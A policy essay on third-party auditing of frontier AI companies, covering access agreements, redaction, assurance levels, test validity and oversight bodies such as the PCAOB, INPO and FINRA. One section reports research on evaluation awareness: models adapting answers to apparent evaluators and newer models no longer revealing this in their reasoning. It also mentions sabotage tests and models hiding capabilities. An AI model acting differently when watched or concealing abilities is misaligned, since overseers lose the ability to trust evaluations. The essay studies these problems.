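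Goodfire will analyse the insides of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but by the definitions used here it is mostly consultancy, even though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but customers would want to know that the company under assessment had once considered buying its assessor.

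### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, partly because OpenAI did not have to sign them, but argues that they fall short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. It presents this as meeting its commitments under September's White House accord and does not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz also reports that former safety researchers at OpenAI found the conditions unacceptable, and hopes that the programme is a first step towards fulfilling Altman's pledge.

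Limited access can be reasonable. Kalkar and colleagues also want access to be proportionate to the question, and Apollo probably does not need to read OpenAI's sales contracts to find out whether a model misbehaved in training. But under their scheme the auditor decides what it needs and writes this down before testing begins, and an oversight body checks whether the request is reasonable. OpenAI has no such body above it. An assessor who may open only the files relevant to an agreed question will also struggle to find problems that nobody thought to ask about, and finding those is one of the main benefits of being inside.

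The rule on interviews is the most restrictive of Apollo's terms. There is a case for it, because employees can be mistaken or repeat a rumour as fact, and a company will not want an offhand remark to appear in a public report. But some of the most important things staff know may never have been written down. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if Apollo found other proof. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined, but not what the engineer had said.

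Employees also have to be willing to talk. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would protect evaluators against retaliation but has no matching condition for the staff who speak to them. Employees are unlikely to speak candidly if they do not know whether an honest answer counts as helping an approved assessor or as leaking. A company that hosts evaluators could state in writing which subjects staff may discuss and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to them.

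### What a redacted report can still tell readers

METR's study at Anthropic is one example of what an auditor may publish. Bot Mutiny gives the main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

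Readers can inspect one part of the case. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers who disagree with METR's choices can therefore see how much those choices change the result.

Much of the rest is redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Interpreting this evidence took judgement, and it is harder for readers to take an expert's word for a judgement than for a measurement.

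Redaction can also mislead readers even when every published statement is true. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty, which only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out.

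Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. The main argument is that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to defer to anyone's judgement. Published evidence would let other companies copy methods that work, and would bring in scientists who stand to suffer from a catastrophe but not to profit much from faster AI development. It would also let people judge the evaluators. If the public sees only verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will be able to tell.

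Cotra goes further and doubts that verification should be the priority, because the companies' present claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She argues that outsiders should first do original research inside the companies, and audit against standards later. Much of what companies say about loss of control is that vague. But OpenAI's agreement with Apollo suggests that a company can be persuaded to make claims specific enough to test. An auditor can also help relying parties by reporting that a claim is too vague to check.

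Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. The Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or the code.

### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. For the weapon claim, the misuse argument is hard to dispute, because attackers could use a full report on how testers got past the filters to do the same.

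Sharing a company's secrets with auditors also creates a security risk, because each outside organisation that holds them is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. METR says it already had outside experts advising it and ran security tests and audits at least once a year. A smaller evaluator might have done less about security, or might never have noticed the attacks.

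Trade secrets are the hardest reason for redaction to assess, because at a frontier company protecting them can also be a safety matter. People who think AI is advancing too fast have reason to welcome Anthropic's refusal to help its rivals move faster, and so do shareholders who want those rivals to stay behind. Readers can't tell from a redacted paragraph which concern motivated the redaction, so someone outside the company needs to read the unredacted text.

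### Ways to protect secrets and still check them

Auditors could be allowed to see the material without taking it away. Kalkar and colleagues propose controlled environments that restrict copying, like the "data vaults" mentioned in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. An oversight body would check an auditor's security and staff beforehand, and an auditor that mishandled secrets could lose its licence and face legal action. Anthropic decided to give METR company equipment and an office, which may serve the same purpose. But a company that owns the computers may be able to see what its auditors search for, so the company and auditors ought to agree on who can read the records of those searches.

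Kalkar and colleagues would also write several versions of each report:

- **The company and the oversight body** get everything. So does a regulator or a court if the company has to fix something.
- **An arbitrator or expert panel** gets the parts that bear on a dispute.
- **A business that uses the model, or its insurer,** gets findings about its own use but not the developer's secrets.
- **Standards bodies and policymakers** get anonymous patterns from many audits.
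- **The public** gets a statement in a fixed format, giving what the auditor examined, the result and its limits.

There are so few frontier companies that readers would soon work out which ones the anonymous patterns described. The public version might also be the bare verdict that Cotra objects to. Qualified scientists could be given a further version, with most of the evidence, to read in a secure room, and could then publish their opinion of the reasoning. That would meet some of Cotra's objection at little risk. Even without this further version, the scheme would improve on METR's study of Anthropic, because an oversight body would have received the evidence that the company removed from the public version.

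### Settling disputes over access

When a company and its auditor disagree about what the auditor needs, the company currently decides. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the auditor record each request and the reasons for it. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, such as a summary of the data or a supervised look at it. If the two sides still disagreed, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. Part of this comes from the Digital Services Act, which lets platforms suggest other ways of meeting researchers' requests for data.

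The same arbitrator could rule on redactions. In METR's case, it could have read the redacted passages and decided that a rounded number or a chart without a scale would protect Anthropic well enough. It could also have set a date for releasing the rest, since many details of how a company trained a model eventually become of little use to rivals.

Even with an arbitrator, auditors will not get everything they ask for, and sometimes the evidence does not exist. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the auditor could not assess, and to treat "insufficient evidence" as a legitimate result. Otherwise a company could get a better result by withholding its most damaging files. In their Michigan example, the state's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer to answer requests for data about its automated system. The agency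 failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, began with a short statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write, and every audit could include one. But readers have to trust the evaluator who writes it, and it has little effect unless somebody acts on it. If insurers and regulators treated "could not assess" as a pass, companies would soon learn to prefer that finding.

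### Testing without permission

Researchers can test the public product without a company's invitation, but they may need protection from the company. A serious test of the weapon claim consists largely of requests that the terms of use forbid, so the company might close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a law or promise that protects people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one protects them from having their accounts blocked.

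Software security has long had such protections, accepted ways to report a flaw, and rewards for finding one. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where many speakers wanted the same for AI. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that protections written for security research may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for discrimination or harmful advice. He also said that real examples of legal fears preventing research would help persuade lawmakers, which suggests that advocates needed better evidence of the problem.

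Reporting flaws was also difficult. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that someone who tests ordinary software knows whom to tell and when, whereas with AI he more or less wrote a paper and put it online. If the flaw is in a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products, it isn't obvious which of them to tell first. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated disclosure that included a way to adjudicate reports.

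Companies reasonably object that a researcher looking for weapon instructions behaves just like a person who wants them. An unconditional safe harbour would give attackers an excuse. Researchers could instead register before they start, agree to keep dangerous output private, and send it to the company before publishing anything. But if the company runs the register, it can turn away its harshest critics, so it would be better for a university or a public body to approve applicants.

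## What an audit conclusion can support

An auditor can report only what its work supports, even if it sees everything it asks for and may publish all of it. It might write "we found no serious problems" after three weeks of questioning a model or after three years inside the company, but readers should trust that sentence far more after three years. Readers can't tell from a seal on a website which kind of audit took place.

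The public may also assume more checking than has happened. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they go on sale.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors could state how much confidence their reports justify. The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

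| Level | Scope and length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system, typically for a few weeks | Several versions of the model, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months | Samples of training and computing records, safety documents, past incidents, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Partly in place |
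| AAL-3, high | The whole company, for several years | Everything, including the model's internals, with authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; perhaps 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption | Not yet; perhaps late 2027 |

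*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also uses a four-step scale, but it rates the AI system rather than the reliability of the audit. Its lowest rating means the assessors had too little access to do the work. The next means they had enough access and found the system below the industry's basic expectations. A "level 2" could therefore mean a moderately reliable audit on one scale and a system that failed its audit on the other.

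Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier company, so cost is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1.

AAL-1 is similar to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic and Apollo Research's four-month assignment at OpenAI have some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal records. But both address particular questions, while an AAL-2 auditor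 also examines how the company makes decisions and checks most or all of its written case for safety. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues find that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet.

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. AAL-4 relies heavily on hardware that certifies what a computer has done. Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that such certificates prove which code ran but not that it behaved correctly, and that the technology for proving what a frontier-sized model computed is not ready for routine use.

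Someone also has to try the higher levels on a real company. Miles Brundage founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote frontier AI auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says the institute plans pilot audits but does not aim to become the auditor itself.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that its model weights, the trained parameters, are secure against theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and they think there are probably many more cases that are not public.

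The claim is too vague to audit until the company says whom the weights are secure against. If RAND is right that nobody can yet provide security against the most capable states, a claim of security against everyone would be false. Suppose the company instead claims that the weights are secure against criminal gangs and any one dishonest employee.

After three weeks at AAL-1, an auditor could say that the company has a sensible written policy on who may access the model weights, and that nothing in the documents or interviews contradicted it. But the auditor has mostly sent questions to the model, which reveals almost nothing about where the weights are stored. The research computers behind the public product might have very little security even if the product itself has excellent security.

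At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it spent four months trying to copy the weights from a sample of storage systems, compared the access records with the list of authorised staff, and found that the controls worked in that sample. Such an audit might catch an account that nobody closed when an employee left, but it could miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a research machine or a customised version in a customer's own data centre.

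An AAL-3 auditor would have no such gaps in its sample, because it could look anywhere. It might conclude that it had monitored every known store of weights for two years and could explain every copy. An intruder who had taken control of the monitoring system could still fool the auditor.

At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would inspect buildings at short notice, take hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report a theft. They could conclude that the records account for every copy of the weights, even if some employees had tried to hide one. They still could not rule out a theft the next month. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which would be hard to detect and have large consequences.

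The levels mainly guard against a company deceiving its auditor, but an honest company can be robbed without noticing. A few days of skilled attempts to steal a dummy file might therefore be more useful for checking this claim than another month of reading documents, and there is little reason to reserve such attempts for the higher levels.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the AALs the broadest audit scope in the literature, but says nobody had proposed auditing whether the people involved understand their own systems. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its access rules without learning whether anyone there still understands the software that enforces them.

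### A test may measure the wrong thing

A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Attacking the company's public website, for example, is a valid test of the website's security but not of whether an employee could copy the weights.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed objected that the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool is accurate. A tool that picked 10% of applicants at random would be useless to everybody, but it would select about 10% of women and 10% of men and so get a ratio close to 1, which is a perfect score.

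Checks on a company's procedures can be invalid too. Auditors using ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, check whether certain processes exist. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria by doing either "the littlest amount" or an enormous amount.

Kalkar and colleagues want evidence that a method works before anyone relies on it. Drug regulators already expect this of laboratory tests, and nuclear regulators check computer predictions of reactor behavior against experimental data. AI evaluators could similarly check whether a model's test scores predict what people manage to do with it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for measuring validity and a pilot by the American standards agency NIST that included field testing and questionnaires for the testers.

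This is much harder for rare disasters, because there are few real outcomes to compare with the scores. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to say so when no reliable method exists. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, which makes it harder to reinterpret a bad score.

### Findings expire

An audit finding applies to particular versions, settings and uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become misleading within days or weeks. Even without changing the model, a company could make a finding out of date by loosening a filter, connecting the model to a new tool or sending some users' questions to a different model. A finding about the security of the model's weights could become out of date if the company opens another data centre.

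An audit finding can become outdated even when the company has changed nothing. Manheim, Martin and colleagues recall in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that people had assumed text-only models could not carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, outsiders released AutoGPT, a program that linked several copies of a model together to pursue a plan. An audit of the model alone would have missed this risk.

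What an audit conclusion can support depends on the model's use as much as its version. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. They would not automatically apply a finding about one setting to another.

Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the frequency of each check on how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch the settings that change daily. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and its status would drop automatically if one of them changed significantly. However, nobody has agreed on what counts as significant. The certificate will lapse every week and customers will ignore it if the threshold is too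 low, but a threshold that is too high will keep the certificate valid after the system has become substantially different from the one audited.

Until there is agreement, an expiry date would help. It would sometimes be wrong, but a buyer could understand it without knowing anything about filters.

### The model may recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, the problem that METR raised about Anthropic's sabotage tests, also limits what an auditor can conclude. Krywko describes related research that Transluce published in August 2026, which found that models adapt to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent AI company employees tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to spot.

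Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor would do well to use both tests and samples, and to say which of them a conclusion is based on.

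This limit affects some claims far more than others. A model's behaviour matters a great deal if the company claims that the model would never try to copy its own weights, but it has no bearing on whether a burglar could get into the data centre.

### Who is competent to audit?

For *Going pro?*, a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and CDT, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI assurance requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of risk management. They doubted that one person could be expert in all three and preferred teams of specialists who can explain their work to each other. Social scientists also belong on some of these teams because, as one auditor argued, writing code for the world requires understanding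 it.

A team checking the weights would need people who can break into computer systems, specialists in data-centre hardware, someone who understands how employees steal secrets, and AI engineers who know where stray copies tend to accumulate. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole conclusion, even if subcontractors did much of the work. Chiodo says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. This seems excessive for auditing a narrow claim, but it is a useful warning for anyone who wants to judge a whole company.

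Some of these skills are rare, and demand for them is rising quickly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies set January dates for their control standards, so the auditors are due before the standards. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) finds too few qualified people to staff a strong system of independent verification organisations, and warns that training more may take longer than many people realise.

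Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in Britain sell AI assurance products or services, and earlier evidence that the supply of outside assurance exceeded demand. Most of that work has little to do with frontier models. Someone who can test a hiring tool for bias cannot necessarily tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, and one interviewee thought even the methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for other generative models. The shortage of qualified auditors may be least severe for the security of model weights, because computer security already has an established profession of people who test defences by attacking them.

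### Exams and certificates

A proficiency test gives an auditor a problem whose answer the examiner already knows. Forensic laboratories use such tests, and Kalkar and colleagues want them for AI evaluators. The tests would cover designing an evaluation, interpreting the results and recognising when the evidence does not support a conclusion. To test audits of model weight security, an examiner could hide a dummy file behind a deliberately weak control and see which teams find it. Examiners could also include systems with no planted fault, to catch auditors who report a fault in every system.

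Two teams could also examine the same evidence separately. If they often reach different conclusions, readers should put little trust in either team's judgement. Agreement would be less informative, since both teams might miss the same problems.

Nearly all the interviewees in *Going pro?* supported some form of professional certification, but they disagreed on who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. BABL AI and ForHumanity already certify AI auditors, each through its own training programme. One interviewee said that some certificates "just look nice" while others show real ability, and that it is hard to know which is which.

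Experienced people may not bother to get a certificate, and Groves and colleagues point out that having one could then become a sign of inexperience. Certificates also date quickly because the field changes so fast. The study concludes that certification is no "silver bullet" and recommends separate tracks for skills such as technical testing, risk management and law. The people it quotes also wanted some way to punish malpractice.

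Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees had interests of their own. Still, their disagreement over who should certify suggests that leaving the choice to the industry would produce several competing certifications. Proficiency tests seem the better place to start. An examiner can run one without settling who controls the profession, and the results would show whether a certificate predicts good work.

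### False comfort

Given these limits, auditing frontier AI now might do more harm than good. Manheim and colleagues argue that creating fixed audit standards is "actively harmful" because it multiplies inconsistent rules that soon fall behind the technology and lets companies use audits to look safe.

An audit seal might lead a hospital to skip checks it would otherwise have run. Companies may also learn to satisfy the auditor's measure instead of reducing the risk. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour audits, warn that almost everyone would be worse off if companies received broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

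Manheim and colleagues object to fixed standards but not to audits. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the standards and would have auditors examine a company's development process and safety culture as well as its models. This would help with outdated rules, but the board could not provide valid tests that scientists have not yet invented.

Narrow conclusions can be useful even while the science of AI evaluation is unsettled. Suppose an AAL-1 auditor learns from the company's own documents that 400 employees can copy the weights without anyone else's approval. That would seriously undermine the company's claim about a single dishonest employee. A favourable result is less useful, but an insurer can still use a finding that certain storage systems withstood certain attacks in November, because the insurer knows what the auditor checked and can ask about the rest.

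The people interviewed for *Going pro?* were divided over whether imperfect standards are a step forward or a route to symbolic compliance. Which they become depends largely on what the auditor publishes. A green tick is much easier to mistake for a guarantee than a sentence that gives the level, version, date and exclusions. It would be sensible to allow no seal for AAL-1 work, and to print the level and expiry date on any seal for a higher level. Some readers will ignore these details anyway, which is a reason not to attach legal benefits to weak audits.

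### Which risks should auditors check?

Lawmakers and researchers also disagree about what audits are for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill on catastrophic risk, counts mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

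Nearly all the harm AI does today would fall below that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues want audits to cover everyday harms too. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. These organisations need evidence about the tools they use as well as the underlying models.

The case for concentrating audits on catastrophic risks is that some mistakes are irreversible. A company can in principle correct an unfair hiring tool and compensate the applicants, but nobody can retrieve stolen model weights once copies have spread. A handful of companies create much of this risk, so a small number of auditors could cover them.

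Brundage and colleagues take a position between the two. They would audit only frontier developers, but their list of risks includes ordinary errors, addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, as well as misuse and theft. They argue that fixing a fault at the developer improves every product built on the model, and that an audit of such a product is not fully trustworthy without an audit of the model. Kalkar and colleagues are right that an audit of the model is not enough either, because it cannot show how a particular employer uses the model.

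Audits of everyday harms and audits of catastrophic risk compete for money and political attention, but less for people, since a specialist in data-centre security would be little help in auditing a hiring tool. Auditing everyday harms also helps a young profession learn from its work. An auditor who approves a hiring tool can find out within a year or two how the applicants fared, and so whether the audit was any good. Auditors of catastrophic risk would get that kind of feedback only if a catastrophe happened.

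## Audit and assurance bodies in other industries

Auditors in older industries have had decades of feedback on their work, much of it from disasters. Several of the bodies that now check companies exist because an earlier kind of check failed. In the table, the SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and the EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.

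| Body | What led to it | Who governs it | Who pays | Its hold over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, 2001–2002 | Five members, whom the SEC appoints | Listed companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | It can fine auditors or bar them from the market |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | The Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Mostly executives of nuclear operators | The operators | Peer pressure and insurance costs |
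| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Securities laws of the 1930s; its present form dates from 2007 | A board with more public than industry members, under the SEC | Brokerage firms | It can fine, suspend or expel brokers |
| Underwriters Laboratories (UL) | Electrical fires, 1890s | A nonprofit, which controls the testing company | Manufacturers | It can refuse or withdraw its mark |
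| Europe's "notified bodies" | European product laws of the 1990s | Their own owners, with national authorities supervising | Manufacturers, who also choose them | They can refuse a certificate that the product needs |
| Health Effects Institute (HEI) | Disputes over vehicle exhaust, 1980 | A board independent of the funders | The EPA and vehicle makers, half each | None |

### Financial audit and the PCAOB

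Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly policed themselves. The large firms reviewed each other's work, and a board funded by the profession supervised the reviews. In late 2001 Deloitte reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave its quality controls a clean report. Andersen published the result in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt. That summer another Andersen client, WorldCom, admitted to an even larger fraud, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with three votes against.

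The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that sets standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, usually the ones that look riskiest, then read the working papers and question the staff. A firm that refuses to cooperate can lose the right to audit listed companies.

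Events in China show how much that power matters. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB's inspectors out of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in companies whose auditors the board could not inspect, which put about 200 Chinese companies at risk of losing their American listings. The inspectors gained access two years later and found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined.

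Results elsewhere are better but not reassuring. The PCAOB's staff reported that in 39% of the audits inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be right, so these figures don't show how many companies publish false accounts. They also overstate how often audits fall short overall, because inspectors look for risky ones.

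Deficiency rates can't show whether inspections improve audits, because a stricter inspector would also find more faults. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux avoided this problem by comparing foreign auditors whose governments allowed PCAOB inspections with those whose governments did not. The auditors subject to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The countries differed in other ways, but this is decent evidence that auditors do better work when someone may check it, as auditors in Gujarat did.

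Auditors have also cheated. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB who passed on confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty. An AI company that learned which tests an auditor would run could similarly train its model on those tests.

The board's political position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill. That July, the PCAOB's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman. By early 2026 the SEC had replaced most of the board and cut its budget by about 9%, to $362 million. The compulsory fee protects the board from the firms it inspects, but the SEC still appoints its members and approves its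 spending.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. They also want it to innovate as fast as the private sector, which the PCAOB has not managed. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's own standards as a stopgap, and it was still replacing some of them twenty years later.

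The larger difference is that accountants have detailed rules to check against. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in fields from nursing homes to children's toys and found that nearly all had specific standards defining what the auditor should examine. An inspector of AI auditors could confirm that they ran the tests they described, but would often have no agreed way to tell whether those were the right tests. The PCAOB also has well over a thousand registered firms, while a board for frontier AI might start with ten. Such a board could examine every audit closely, but would find it hard to expel an auditor if no other could replace it.

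### INPO and the nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The government had licensed the plant and its operators, and similar trouble at another reactor eighteen months earlier had gone largely unheeded. The nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to set standards for running plants and to share what they learned from mishaps.

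About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each nuclear plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, watches people work and checks equipment, and INPO then grades the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know how it performed. Joseph Rees named his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

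INPO has no legal powers, but the industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, can close a plant. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relies on this outside backing. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the two top executives soon left.

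American reactors have become much more reliable since 1980. The typical reactor then had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it usually had none. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Not all of this improvement is due to INPO, because the NRC also became stricter and companies earned more by keeping their plants running. Both bodies also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure in one spot.

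The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an attractive model for AI because its inspectors know the work and get candid answers. Manheim and colleagues also point to the nuclear industry's attention to safety culture (how seriously staff and managers take safety in practice), which AI audits tend to neglect. Like nuclear operators, AI companies may depend on each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring harsh regulation for all.

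But the nuclear companies of 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they could help each other run plants safely without losing customers, whereas an AI company that shows rivals how it trains its models may lose its lead. Nuclear operators also already had a regulator that could close their plants, and frontier AI companies have no equivalent. INPO's secrecy is another limitation, because insurers and other operators can see its grades but the people who live near a plant cannot.

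### FINRA and the brokers

FINRA oversees American stockbrokers. A 1938 law allowed brokers to regulate themselves through an association supervised by the SEC, and FINRA took over that role in 2007. Firms that sell securities to the public generally must join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can expel them, which would force most of them to close. Although it is called self-regulatory, its board must have more public members than industry members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

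FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects complaints that FINRA is too gentle with large firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of FINRA enforcement, has said that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors. It labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it may prefer a strict reading of the rules, but FINRA would have needed a very lenient reading to label none of the 13.

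A broader 2019 study by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database. It reported that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year. FINRA lets many offenders keep working, but anyone can look up an adviser's record before investing, and outsiders could measure FINRA's leniency only because it publishes the data.

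### Copying FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on FINRA. The plan in Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* works roughly like this:

1. The body sets benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
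2. Companies voluntarily hand over frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Government laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved themselves, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

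Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. If things became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

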